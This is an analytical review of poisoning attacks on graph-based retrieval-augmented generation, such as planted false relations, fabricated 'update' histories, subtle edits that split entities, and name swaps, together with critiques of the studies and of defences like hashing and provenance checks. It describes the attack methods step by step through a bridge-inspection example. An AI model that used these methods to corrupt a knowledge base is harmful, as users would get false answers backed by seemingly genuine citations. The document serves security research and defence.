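Much of the attack's strength came from the supporting relations. In an ablation, removing them lowered its success by 40 to 60 points. This fits the explanation that ranking protects the graph, since a false relation without connections did much worse. But the supporting relations also give the model more text about the false entity, which may make the false claim more convincing once retrieved. Removing them takes away both effects, so the ablation can't show how much of the difference was due to rank.

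Most of the ablations also assume that the attacker knows the graph. This makes it easier to isolate one component, because a failure can't come from guessing the wrong relation. But it also gives the attacker an advantage that the rest of the study rules out, so the 40 to 60 points may not apply to an attacker who has only the questions.

Liang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 100% under attack, meaning that the answers to questions outside the target set did not change, whether or not they were correct. This suggests that operators would have little reason to notice the attack.

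### How much of the success belongs to the attack

Liang and colleagues did not subtract the clean error rate from these untargeted success rates. Suppose that a system gets a share *e* of the questions wrong before the attack, that all of those stay wrong, and that the measured success rate is *s*. The share of originally correct answers that the attack overturned is then

(*s* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

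If the graph-based system had been wrong on 30% of the MuSiQue questions before the attacks, GRAGPoison would have overturned 85% of the correct answers instead of the reported 89%, and PoisonedRAG 39% instead of 58%. GRAGPoison's advantage would grow because both attacks faced the same system and the same initial mistakes.

The comparison between vector and graph retrieval is less certain, because the two systems may have had different error rates before the attack. After the PoisonedRAG attack, vector retrieval still answered 11.6% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, and the graph-based system 42.4%. Even if the graph-based system had made no mistakes before the attack, initial errors could explain the whole difference only if vector retrieval had started at 27% correct or lower. Small models sometimes score that low on MuSiQue. On the cyber-security questions, vector retrieval would have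 had to start at 8% or lower, which is much less plausible.

A separate experiment in *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. It compared both attacks with the paper's own, and counted an attack as successful only when GPT-4o judged that the output supported the attacker's chosen answer. The table shows the success rates in percent. The stories and medical questions come from a test set made for graph-based retrieval.

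| Attack and system | Stories | Medical | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, vector retrieval | 82.9 | 72.2 | 84.2 |
| PoisonedRAG, local search | 51.5 | 15.2 | 53.6 |
| PoisonedRAG, global search | 15.4 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| GRAGPoison, vector retrieval | 80.6 | 69.9 | 87.9 |
| GRAGPoison, local search | 52.4 | 28.7 | 80.2 |
| GRAGPoison, global search | 12.9 | 12.6 | 6.7 |

PoisonedRAG again did much worse against the graph. On MuSiQue its success rate fell by about 31 points with local search, almost exactly as much as Liang and colleagues had measured. For questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, Chen and colleagues reported a larger fall, from 82.5% to 46.4%. The graph therefore does resist this attack, at least with local search, and the result doesn't come from counting ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

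GRAGPoison's advantage is less consistent. It was large on MuSiQue, moderate on the medical questions and less than one point on the stories. Even on MuSiQue, GRAGPoison succeeded more often against vector retrieval than against local search. An attack designed for the graph narrowed the gap between the two retrieval methods on that dataset, but these results don't show that a graph is easier to poison than plain text.

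The attack succeeded least often with global search. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of planted text, which can't dominate the summary of a whole community. Global search also tends to lose the details needed to answer MuSiQue questions, so it may sometimes have given neither the right answer nor the attacker's. A targeted success rate counts both that outcome and a correct answer as failed attacks.

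The re-run also has limitations. Chen and colleagues rebuilt GRAGPoison from its published description and tested it on a compact reimplementation of Microsoft GraphRAG. They planted one text per question, whereas the original PoisonedRAG experiments used five. They also had an interest in promoting their own new attack, which outperformed both older ones on average in every graph system they tried. Still, the re-run is useful because a different team reproduced the fall in PoisonedRAG's success with a stricter definition.

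The way Liang and colleagues obtained their questions may have helped GRAGPoison. A language model wrote the questions from paths sampled in the graph that Microsoft GraphRAG had built, as described in an appendix. Each question therefore depended on relations that the extractor had already recorded, which makes the relations easier to infer. If the sampled paths overlapped more than real users' questions do, the method would also find more relations to share. Set cover doesn't reduce the number of false relations needed when the questions have no relation in common.

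The table's results for the two attacks come from experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024. The graph-based systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model might extract the planted relations more reliably, which would help the attacker, or it might better detect that two firms cannot both be the bridge's only inspector. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

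The paper's results also call for caution because some of its figures are inconsistent. The text reports a 23.5-point drop for the medical questions, but the table shows that drop for the cyber-security questions. The table gives PoisonedRAG the same figures for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones. Targeted attacks normally succeed less often, so this is probably a copying error, and the comparison with PoisonedRAG there is of little use.

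Which of the two attacks succeeds more often may also depend on the system. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) compared them with equal amounts of planted material and found the opposite order. Text aimed at the question succeeded 33 times out of 150, and falsified shared relations succeeded 22 times.

### Defences that failed

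Liang and colleagues tested several defences, most of them familiar from vector retrieval, and none stopped GRAGPoison. One was to paraphrase the user's question before the search. In principle, this could weaken PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts contain the question's exact wording, but Zou and colleagues found it insufficient even against that attack. GRAGPoison depends instead on an entity and its links. Whether a user asks who inspected Tessel Bridge or which firm examined it, the system starts from the same bridge and finds the same false relation.

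Another defence relies on what the model learned in training. It can help when a planted text contradicts a well-known fact, but no model would have learned who inspected a small bridge in 2021. A model that favoured its training over retrieved text would also reject genuine updates, and providing those is one purpose of retrieval.

Consistency checks also failed, perhaps partly because the supporting relations surround the false claim with statements that agree with it. In the bridge example, a document describing Ostrand's other surveys, its staff and its office would be internally consistent. It would contradict the newspaper story, but finding that contradiction would not show which source is wrong.

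The fourth defence filters text by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected each word is to a language model. For a text of *n* words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ | earlier words)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word before seeing it. Random characters or a string of search terms produce a high value. GRAGPoison has a language model write its narratives, and ordinary fluent prose produces a low value whether or not it is true. A filter strict enough to catch these texts would also remove many honest documents. Liang and colleagues also tested labels that tell the model how far to trust each source, an approach that others have developed further.

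The supporting relations leave a trace in the graph's own records. In the numerical example, Ostrand has seven links. Six come from the planted document (the five supporting relations and the false inspection), and the link to its licensing office comes from the directory. Combined degree counts all seven, regardless of source. If the ranking instead counted the separate documents behind an entity's links, Ostrand would score two, and the five supporting relations would add nothing. Both standard systems already store the source chunks needed for this count. An attacker could spread the relations over several documents, but unless the system accepts documents from anyone, this would take more work and give operators more chances to notice.

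## False updates presented as newer facts

GRAGPoison plants a false relation beside the true one, but the two contradict each other, so the model may still choose the true one. KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison), an attack by Chen and colleagues, avoids this contradiction. Its planted text presents the true fact as once correct and then describes how a newer, false fact replaced it.

The bridge documents leave room for such a story. The Northern Works Agency licensed Halvard Engineering in 2018, and its website mentions that it reviews every licence after five years. Suppose an attacker plants a document, K1, describing a review in 2023 after which Halvard's licence passed to the Coastal Roads Office. Nothing in the three genuine documents rules this out. A model that merges the descriptions of Halvard might write:

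> Halvard Engineering is a forty-person firm that surveys road bridges. The Northern Works Agency licensed it in 2018, and the Coastal Roads Office has licensed it since 2023.
>
> Source chunks: A1, B1, K1

Someone who asks which agency licenses Halvard now gets the wrong answer, and two of the three listed sources are genuine.

### How the attack builds a history

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish text on public pages that the system is likely to collect. The attacker can also query the system, but cannot see its documents, its graph or the internals of its models.

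The attacker first asks the target question to learn the system's current answer, which supplies a true fact and often a date. A language model then writes a short history that starts with earlier background, then gives the true fact, and ends with the false one. The false fact gets the latest date, in practice the day of the attack, and the text attributes the change to a source that sounds authoritative.

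Because the history repeats the true fact, the extractor links the false entities to a well-connected part of the graph. PoisonedRAG's bare claims lacked such links. The model then treats the false fact as current because it has the later date.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, based on the perplexity of a text Y for a language model that has already read X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|),

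where C-PPL stands for conditional perplexity and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. A flat contradiction of known facts has a low probability and therefore a high perplexity. A transition lowers the perplexity because it makes the false fact the natural next step.

Part of this reduction in perplexity comes from the longer text. Suppose a false statement of 40 tokens has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, which gives a perplexity of 10. If a 40-token transition is just as improbable but makes the false statement certain to follow, the perplexity of all 80 tokens falls to 10^(40/80), or about 3.2, even though the whole text is no more probable than the false statement was alone. Neither Microsoft GraphRAG nor LightRAG computes perplexity, so the experiments are better evidence than the derivation.

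An attacker with several target questions can also link the false histories. KEPo pairs the histories whose wrong answers are most similar, finds the entity with the most links in each, and has a model invent relations between those entities. In the bridge example, another planted document might describe a second firm's licence passing to the Coastal Roads Office. A statement that both transfers were part of one reorganization would make each seem to confirm the other. The links also create a larger community, which is more likely to be relevant to a question.

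Linking raised the average success rate by only 0.9 to 1.8 points on the graph-based systems. The benefit levelled off at about five linked texts and shrank slightly at eight, probably because the additional histories had less in common.

### How often it worked

Chen and colleagues used GraphRAG-Bench, the collection of old novels and medical guidelines from *When to use Graphs in RAG*. They left out its creative-writing questions, which have no single correct answer, and added MuSiQue. They used GPT-4o to judge success by the same test as for the older attacks, and this test also ruled out outputs that contradicted the attacker's answer elsewhere. The table shows success rates in percent for KEPo without linked histories. The last column gives the average for CorruptRAG, the attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which was the best of three older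 attacks in every row.

| System | Stories | Medical | MuSiQue | KEPo average | Best older attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector retrieval | 83.1 | 71.2 | 85.2 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 70.3 | 63.2 | 83.2 | 72.2 | 54.1 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 41.6 | 43.3 | 10.3 | 31.7 | 18.7 |
| LightRAG, local search | 63.3 | 57.4 | 75.1 | 65.3 | 57.8 |
| LightRAG, global search | 50.7 | 42.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 | 42.3 |
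| HippoRAG 2 | 72.6 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 61.7 | 52.4 |

KEPo did no better than the older attacks against vector retrieval, but it beat them by 7 to 18 points on the graph-based systems. It also succeeded on 63.1% of the questions that Microsoft's local search had answered correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes do not explain its success.

Chen and colleagues report that attacks made for vector retrieval lose up to 80% of their success on graph-based systems. This relative loss varies widely. With Microsoft's local search, PoisonedRAG lost 79% of its success on the medical questions but only 38% on the stories, and with global search some losses exceeded 80%. Averaged over the three question sets, moving from vector retrieval to local search cut PoisonedRAG's success by half and KEPo's by about a tenth, even though PoisonedRAG had five planted texts per question and KEPo only one.

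The results for global search may not apply to Microsoft's own software. The compact version that Chen and colleagues tested ranks the communities and reads only the top ones. Microsoft's version processes all the summaries in batches, so planted material that survived summarizing would always reach the model.

Much of the attack's success seems to come from the history itself. On the stories, with LightRAG's local search, success fell from 63.3% to 45.4% without the passage leading up to the true fact, and to 46.5% without the transition from the true fact to the false one. Without either, it was 36.6%, almost the same as PoisonedRAG's 36.8%. Liang and colleagues had likewise found that GRAGPoison lost 18.3% on average without temporal ordering. But some of the loss could come from length alone, since removing parts of the history may also have shortened the text, and in a separate test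 success rose with length up to about 100 words.

The planted text also did not need to displace the genuine evidence. On the medical questions, with LightRAG's local search, it ranked first only 4.9% of the time but reached the top ten 69.1% of the time, so the model must often have received higher-ranked material and still given the attacker's answer. Success rates changed little when the researchers replaced the answering model with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-14B or Llama 3.1 8B, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

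Three defences had almost no effect: paraphrasing the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out passages that looked like commands. On the stories, with global search, the attack's success rate fell from 41.6% to between 41.0% and 41.5%. The defences failed because a false history contains no commands and doesn't depend on the question's exact wording, and none of them checked whether the reported change had happened.

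Novels are an odd test of false updates because their plots do not change. The controlled test on building regulations, which do change, used fabricated amendment notices.

### Three dates for one document

Checking an update is a problem of provenance because every document involves three dates. For K1 they might be:

| Date | Value for K1 | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| When the system added the document | 3 June 2026 | The operator's software |
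| Publication date printed in the document | 14 November 2023 | Whoever wrote or edited the text |
| Date given for the transfer of the licence | 2 October 2023 | Whoever wrote or edited the text |

The operator controls only the date of addition. The attacker can choose the other two dates so that they agree with each other and with the five-year review. The date of addition shows that the only evidence for a change in 2023 arrived in 2026, which is a reason to check with the agency. It does not prove that K1 is false, since operators also add genuine old documents late.

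Systems can lose this distinction when they assign dates to facts. *NuggetIndex* (2026) describes an index of short factual statements, each with a period of validity taken from the text where possible and otherwise from the document's timestamp. The paper warns that the system may mistake an editorial correction for a change in the world. If the trade directory had first named the wrong agency and then fixed the error, the index could record a transfer that never took place.

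Even an accurate collection date can mislead the model that writes the answer. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with its correct revision date. They swapped only the collection dates, which differed by one day. When the older version had the collection date that matched the date in the question, accuracy fell by 37.6 to 51.4 points across five open-weight models. For Qwen2.5-72B, it fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. Most of the loss remained when the models were told not to choose by collection date.

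GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects, and swaps between dates far from the one in the question had much less effect. The experiment involved neither a graph nor an attacker. Still, operators who use weaker models have reason to keep collection dates for their own checks instead of putting them in the prompt.

### Rules for conflicting claims

Several systems from 2026 settle conflicts when they store a relation, before any query. Most manage memory for AI agents, but the same rules could apply to a graph built from documents. *TOKI* (2026) stores each fact with its period of validity, the time the system recorded it, its source, and a confidence score. It treats two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and relation, different objects, and overlapping periods of validity.

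Suppose the graph records Halvard's licence from the Northern Works Agency as valid from 2018 with no end date. K1's licence, valid from 2023, overlaps with it, so the system finds a contradiction. If the system also accepts K1's account of when the old licence ended, the periods become

[2018, 2023) and [2023, ∞),

which share no moment, and the contradiction disappears. *MemGraphRAG* (2026), which checks for conflicts while building a graph from documents, explicitly tells its model that facts with separate periods do not conflict. That is correct for a genuine change of licence, and it gives a false update the opening it needs.

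When a system finds conflicting claims, it needs a rule for choosing between them. *post-graph-rag* (2026) uses the order of the documents, because many texts contain no dates. It treats the later claim as current and marks the earlier one as superseded without deleting it. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a ledger of claims with validity dates and a trust level for each source. A newer claim replaces the current one if its source is equally trusted, but a claim from a less trusted source is recorded as a dispute and leaves the current value unchanged.

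The table applies these and other possible rules to the licence. The entries follow from the rules' logic and are not experimental results.

| Rule | False claims it stops | False claims it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The latest date in the text wins | A claim that another agency licensed Halvard before 2018 | K1, or any other claim with a later date |
| The last document to arrive wins | Claims that arrived before the newest genuine document, whatever their dates | Any claim planted after the genuine documents, even without a date |
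| The more trusted source wins, or the newer one if trust is equal | K1 on an unknown website | K1's story inserted into a trusted directory |
| Both claims stay, marked as contested | Silent replacement of the true agency | Claims meant only to prevent a clear answer |
| Separate periods do not conflict | Rival licences for the same years | K1, if the system accepts its end date for the old licence |

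Ranking sources by authority helps only if the operator assigns the authority. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes ConflictRAG, a system that ranks sources by criteria taken from the text itself, including authority and recency. An attacker using KEPo writes those parts of the text. A confidence score has a similar weakness if it measures how reliably a model extracts the claim, because a clearly worded falsehood is easy to extract.

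Keeping both claims has some experimental support. *MoM* (2026) reports a test with 140 pairs of conflicting reports about an object's location, where nothing showed which report was newer or more authoritative. A memory that marked both reports as contested flagged every conflict, and it answered 97.9% of the questions correctly after a later event settled the conflict. A memory that always accepted the last report gave one confident answer, which was right only by chance. But the later events in this test were genuine, and an attacker could plant a false one. Every harmless-looking contradiction would also leave users without a clear answer until it was settled.

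Another approach is to limit when a fact may change. *RAGShield* (2026), a defence for government documents, keeps a register of numerical claims and accepts a new value only during the responsible agency's usual update period. It also checks digital signatures on sources. A similar rule for licences would reject a transfer in 2021, two years before Halvard's review was due. K1 gives 2023, so it would pass the date check but fail a check for the agency's signature.

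Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrustRAG*, tested directly whether software can tell a real change from an invented one. Their system compares retrieved passages when a user asks a question, without any information about the reputation of the sources. It scores the case for a genuine change as

score = τ × g,

where τ measures how clearly the text puts the two facts in order, and g how well a specific event connects them. A clear order (1) with only a vague event (0.5) scores 0.5, below the threshold of 0.75. The system also looks for signs of manipulation, such as support that lacks variety or conflicts with related facts, and it leaves the case unresolved if no explanation is clearly ahead.

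The four older methods in the comparison misclassified 5.4 to 7.5% of manipulated facts as genuine changes when attackers only reworded their claims, and 16.2 to 25.1% when attackers added a false date or event. EvoTrustRAG's share rose from 5.7% to 8.6%, and reached 16.0% when attackers also added supporting facts and tailored the text to its scoring rules. A system that accepts fewer updates also misses more genuine ones. EvoTrustRAG recognized 83.4% of genuine changes, but only 64.8% without its test for a specific event.

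The method cannot recover the truth if every retrieved passage supports the false story. It would also have difficulty with K1, since B1's statement about 2018 is compatible with a later transfer. A letter from the Northern Works Agency would settle whether the transfer happened, but it isn't in the collection.

If the operator later learns that K1 is false, the date it was added becomes more useful. *WorldDB* (2026) describes a graph memory that stores both when a fact was true and when the system learned it, and lets users query the graph as it stood at an earlier time. With such a record, the operator could see what the graph contained on 2 June 2026, the day before K1 arrived. If a merged description has overwritten the earlier one, the operator would need a saved copy of the old graph to see this.

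## Small edits to documents already in the corpus

Changing a few words in a trusted document already in the collection is harder for readers to notice than adding a false licence notice, because the citation still leads to a respected source. The operator's software also records when a new document, such as the false notice, arrives.

Wen and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind. The targeted attack changes the answers to chosen questions. The universal attack damages the whole graph, so the system gets many questions wrong whatever users ask.

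### Rewriting the passages around one entity

The targeted attack starts from a question and has a language model pick one entity in it. It then looks for the community in which a small change would matter most. For each community that contains the entity, it computes

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + T),

where D is the number of links the entity has within the community, C is its betweenness (the share of shortest paths between other entities that run through it), and T is the length of the community's summary.

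The bridge graph is a chain from Tessel Bridge through Halvard Engineering and the Northern Works Agency to Port Ellery. Halvard has two links and lies on the shortest path for two of the three pairs of other entities, so its numerator is (1 + 2)(1 + 2/3) = 5. The numerator for Tessel Bridge, at the end of the chain, is (1 + 1)(1 + 0) = 2. The summary's length matters less because of the logarithm, and a 1,000-word summary lowers the score by only 23% relative to a 200-word one.

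Next, the attack collects the chunks linked to the entity and its direct neighbours. It ranks them by a weighted sum of how central the chunk's entity is (0.5), how similar the chunk is to the question (0.3), and how emotive its tone is (0.2). GPT-4o rewrites the top chunks, changing facts or tone but keeping the style, and the system rebuilds its graph from the edited text.

The table shows the results for Microsoft GraphRAG on three texts. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the answer had changed as the attacker intended.

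| Text | Success: targeted edits | Success: PoisonedRAG | Words changed: minimum | Words changed: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 71.5% | 48 | 155 |
| Wikipedia on the 2007–2008 financial crisis | 89.5% | 68.9% | 76 | 325 |
| Wikipedia on the Japanese asset price bubble | 91.2% | 70.8% | 113 | 334 |

Rewriting only the top chunk succeeded 55.8% of the time, two chunks 81.3%, and three chunks 91.2%. More chunks brought no further gain.

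The paper's introduction cites the 93.1% alongside the smallest edit, 48 words out of 94,496, although the average edit to that book was three times as long. The total also looks like a count of characters rather than words, since English editions of *The Little Prince* have roughly 17,000 words. The size of the graph supports this. Microsoft GraphRAG extracted 104 entities, but 94,496 words would yield about a thousand at the rate Edge and colleagues found in their podcasts. If the total is 17,000 words, the average edit changed about 0.9% of the book instead of the reported 0.164%. If the other totals are also characters, the average edits to the two Wikipedia articles changed between 4 and 5% of the text, or a few sentences in each rewritten chunk, which a person comparing the two versions would probably notice.

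The tests were small, with only 20 to 30 multi-hop questions per text. GPT-4o wrote the questions, which people then reviewed, and it also rewrote the chunks and judged whether the attack had worked. A success rate of 93.1% corresponds to 27 of 29 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 98%. No whole number of successes out of 20 to 30 gives 89.5% or 91.2%, so those figures may be averages over several runs, though the paper mentions none. The attack's lead over PoisonedRAG is about 20 percentage points on every text, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the differences between the texts are too small to interpret.

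Each collection was also a single long document, so no second source could contradict the edited one. In a collection with five accounts of the financial crisis, the merged descriptions would include the four unedited versions alongside the edited one. The result applies more directly to facts that only one document reports, like the inspection of Tessel Bridge.

### An attacker who needs the graph

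Wen and colleagues say the attacker has no access to the finished graph. But the formula for V requires an entity's links, its betweenness and the length of the community summaries, which exist only after someone has built a graph. An attacker could build a substitute from the same public page, though the paper doesn't describe this. That would be easiest in an experiment like this one, where one public page is the whole collection. An attacker targeting a company's collection would lack most of the documents.

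In *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues study another way to get the missing information, in which an attacker reconstructs a hidden graph by asking the system a limited number of questions. That would add a step, and it assumes that the attacker can use the system.

Tests of the individual components suggest how an attacker without the graph would do. When only an entity's position in the graph decided which chunks to rewrite, 65.3% of attacks succeeded. The success rate was 58.2% using only similarity to the question, which an attacker can estimate from the text, and 51.7% using only tone. Wen and colleagues don't report a test of similarity and tone together. PoisonedRAG, which adds documents and needs no graph, averaged 70.4% on the same texts. So the experiments show edits beating added documents only when the attacker knows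 the graph or can approximate it.

### One firm becomes two

The universal attack aims to weaken the connections between expressions that refer to the same thing, not to change facts. A language model lists these expressions in each chunk, such as "Halvard Engineering", "the firm" and "it", and proposes rewrites. It might replace a pronoun with a vague phrase or change the form of a name.

Suppose the attacker changes the name in the newspaper story, A1, from "Halvard Engineering" to "Halvard's surveyors". The story is still true. Before the edit, the graph contained this path:

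Tessel Bridge ← inspected (A1) – Halvard Engineering ← licensed (B1) – Northern Works Agency

After it, the one node has become two, and the path is broken:

Tessel Bridge ← inspected (A1) – Halvard's surveyors

Halvard Engineering ← licensed (B1) – Northern Works Agency

If someone asks which agency licensed the firm that inspected the bridge, the system may reply that the documents don't contain the answer, or it may name an agency from another part of the graph. A reader who opens A1 and B1 will find two accurate, correctly sourced statements. Checking each citation can't reveal the attack, because the damage is the missing connection between the two statements.

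Graph-based systems merge entities across chunks by matching their names. Wen and colleagues say the systems rely on pronouns and similar cues for this, but pronouns matter one step earlier, when the model reading a chunk has to work out what "it" stands for. Changing a pronoun can therefore make the model drop a relation or attach it to the wrong entity, while changing a name can split an entity across chunks.

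The attack scores each candidate rewrite by

score = αE + βR + γ(1 − s),

where E and R measure how far the extracted entities and relations differ from those of the original chunk, and s is the similarity between the two versions' vectors. Wen and colleagues say that the score favours rewrites close to the original in meaning. As printed, it does the opposite, because the last term grows as similarity falls, and that term has the largest weight (0.5, against 0.25 for each of the others). Either the formula contains a misprint or the attack preferred edits that changed the meaning more, within the limits that the researchers had set for the candidates.

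### Nine questions out of twenty

The universal attack changed 32 words in *The Little Prince* and 60 in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to references, lowered accuracy to 85% in both systems.

All of these figures are multiples of five, which fits a test of 20 questions. Microsoft GraphRAG would then have answered 19 correctly before the attack and 10 after it. The 95% confidence interval for 10 correct answers out of 20 is about 30% to 70%, so the size of the fall is uncertain, although a loss of nine questions is unlikely to be chance. The paper gives one accuracy figure per system and doesn't specify which of the two texts it comes from. Its comparisons between settings are even weaker evidence, since using equal weights in the scoring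 formula changed the accuracy after the attack from 50% to 55%, a difference of one question.

To show how the attack works, Wen and colleagues compared the graphs from the original and edited texts. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both graphs divided by the number in either.

| System and text | Entities, before and after | Original entities kept | Entity overlap | Links, before and after | Original links kept | Link overlap |
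|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, war article | 347, 327 | 56% | 0.41 | 379, 390 | 28% | 0.16 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104, 97 | 58% | 0.43 | 119, 121 | 35% | 0.21 |
| LightRAG, war article | 436, 405 | 43% | 0.29 | 388, 378 | 14% | 0.08 |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163, 131 | 39% | 0.28 | 175, 167 | 23% | 0.14 |

These graphs differ a great deal, but the table doesn't support the explanation well. Splitting an entity in two adds an entity, but all four graphs lost entities. The edits also seem too few to have caused all of the differences. In the war article, changing 60 words coincided with the loss of 274 of the 379 links in Microsoft's graph, more than four for each changed word.

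The low link overlap adds little evidence beyond the entity overlap, because a link can match only if the entities at both ends match. If each entity has a 56% chance of surviving under the same name, a link between two of them has about a 31% chance (0.56²) of matching, even if nothing else has changed. Microsoft's graph of the war article kept 28% of its links.

Much of the difference could come from building a graph twice. Amirmoshiri, Sahneh and Jangjou (2026), in *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence*, extracted entities from one pharmaceutical document twice, with the same model and settings, and got 94 entities the first time and 91 the second. When they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, they got 83 and 86. The descriptions and the links to source chunks differed too. Two runs can also differ more in which entities the model extracts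 than in how many.

Edits can add to this variation by moving the boundaries between chunks. When software cuts a text every 600 tokens, adding one token shifts every later boundary. The model then reads slightly different chunks and may extract different information from passages that nobody edited. In a collection of one long document, this can affect most of the graph. Amirmoshiri and colleagues cut their documents at paragraphs and tables instead, so that an edit changes only the chunk that contains it.

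Wen and colleagues do not report building a second graph from the unedited text as a control, which would have shown how much overlap to expect without an attack. *SlideChain* (2025), which records what models extract from lecture slides, provides a suitable procedure by running the whole extraction twice under identical settings and computing the Jaccard similarity of the results.

The accuracy figures are better evidence than the overlaps because the synonym test is a partial control. The synonym edits also required a new graph, but after them Microsoft GraphRAG lost only two correct answers and LightRAG one. Rebuilding alone therefore probably doesn't explain the loss of nine after the edits to references. Those edits did harm the answers, but it is unclear how much of the harm came from split entities.

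### Swapping names of the same type

LogicPoison, which Xiao and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, replaces the names of entities with others of the same type, such as one firm or town with another. These swaps are meant to break the graph's hubs and the links between its parts.

The bridge documents show why such swaps must be selective. If an attacker exchanged Halvard Engineering and Ostrand Surveys in every document, only two labels in the graph would change places. The firm that inspected Tessel Bridge would still have a licence from the Northern Works Agency, so a question that named neither firm would get the same answer. If the attacker swapped the names only in the newspaper story, the graph would link the bridge to Ostrand, and the path would lead to Ostrand's real licence from the Coastal Roads Office.

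When blurring splits Halvard into two nodes, both carry true statements, but retrieval tends to miss the answer. Swapping leaves a complete path whose first link is false. The edited sentence still reads naturally and still has a firm inspecting a bridge, so neither a grammar check nor a rule about which types of entity a relation may join would catch the change. Swapping an entity that connects many others does the most damage, because every question whose path runs through it can go wrong.

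### Merging too little and merging too much

Entities also split into duplicate nodes without any attacker. Meher and Domeniconi (2025), in *Inside CORE-KG*, built graphs from 20 court cases about human smuggling, in which the same person can appear as a defendant, a driver or a surname. With a lightly adapted version of Microsoft's method, an average of 30.53% of the nodes were duplicates; in one case, 32 of 94 were. Their own system first uses a language model to replace the different expressions for a person or place with one name. Without that step, its duplication rate rose by 28.25%.

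Operators already tolerate some split entities in such a graph, so an attack that splits a few more is harder to notice. Merging duplicates after extraction could help against both. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this by grouping entities by type, comparing vectors made from the entities themselves, their neighbours or both, and joining those whose similarity passes a threshold. Together with a step that removes doubtful relations, this cut about 40% of the entities and relations from the graphs and improved the answers of four graph-based systems on four sets of questions.

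Zheng and colleagues don't report a test on deliberately split entities, which may be harder to rejoin than ordinary duplicates. After the edit to the newspaper story, the only neighbour of "Halvard's surveyors" is the bridge, and the only neighbour of "Halvard Engineering" is the agency, so comparing their neighbours would show no overlap. Their names and descriptions are still similar, so a method that compares those has a better chance of rejoining them.

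Many systems depend more on lists of known names. *post-graph-rag* merges entities by a standard name and recorded aliases. Amirmoshiri and colleagues use aliases and a table of synonyms, so that "MeCN", "ACN" and "acetonitrile" are treated as one chemical. Of the 2,699 merges in their graph, 88.8% came from matching names, aliases and synonyms, and only 2% from vector similarity, which had to exceed 0.92. These lists are reliable for names that people use, but an attacker can invent a form that isn't on any list. Whether that form is then recorded as an alias depends on the extraction model. In the tests for *post-graph-rag*, changing only this model tripled the number of aliases.

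A lower threshold would rejoin more of the split entities, but it would also merge different firms with similar names. For this reason, Amirmoshiri and colleagues added rules that block chemically invalid merges. *ShadowMerge* (2026), an attack that adds content to the memory of AI agents, exploits merging to place false relations in the neighbourhood of a trusted entity, and succeeds in 95.8% of cases. Tuning the threshold only to prevent splits makes this kind of attack easier.

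### What would catch an edit

Wen and colleagues tried three detectors, and all failed. A perplexity filter, which looks for unnatural wording, reached an F1 score of 0.07 against the targeted edits and 0.04 against the universal ones. A language model that classified each chunk as clean or poisoned scored 0.13 and 0.11. The third detector, which they used only against the universal attack, compared the meaning of the original and edited chunks. It scored 0.07 and found 6% of the edited chunks.

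That last result is odd because this detector has the original text, and a word-for-word comparison of the two versions would find every edit. The detector missed the edits because it looked for large changes in meaning, and they changed only a few words. An exact comparison would have been simpler, although it would also flag every honest correction.

An operator can use a cryptographic hash to check quickly whether a document has changed at all. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and in practice any change, even to a single letter, produces a different code. The operator stores the code when the document enters the collection, then computes it again before each rebuild and compares the two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of government advice, describes hashes as a way to detect even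 subtle changes and decide which data to quarantine. The guidance itself, IC3's *AI Data Security*, also recommends digital signatures and tracking where data came from.

A hash can reveal changes made to a document after the hash was computed, but not earlier ones. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* describes two attacks covered in the same guidance. In one, an attacker takes over an expired web address that a dataset points to and changes the page. A hash of the original page would expose this. In the other, an attacker edits Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it. The hash matches because the operator computed it from the altered text. Using a version of the article that has stood for several weeks, instead of the newest one, would give other editors time to undo a false edit.

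Hashes are also of limited use for documents that change constantly. In the pharmaceutical collection, 31 of the 38 files were dated snapshots of two reports, which grew from about 2,000 words to more than 25,000. Every snapshot has a new hash, which shows only that the file changed, and the operator already knows that. A version history is more useful there because it shows which words changed, when, and often who changed them. Someone still has to read the changes, and a reviewer who doesn't know how the graph merges names would approve an edit from "Halvard Engineering" to "Halvard's surveyors" because it looks stylistic.

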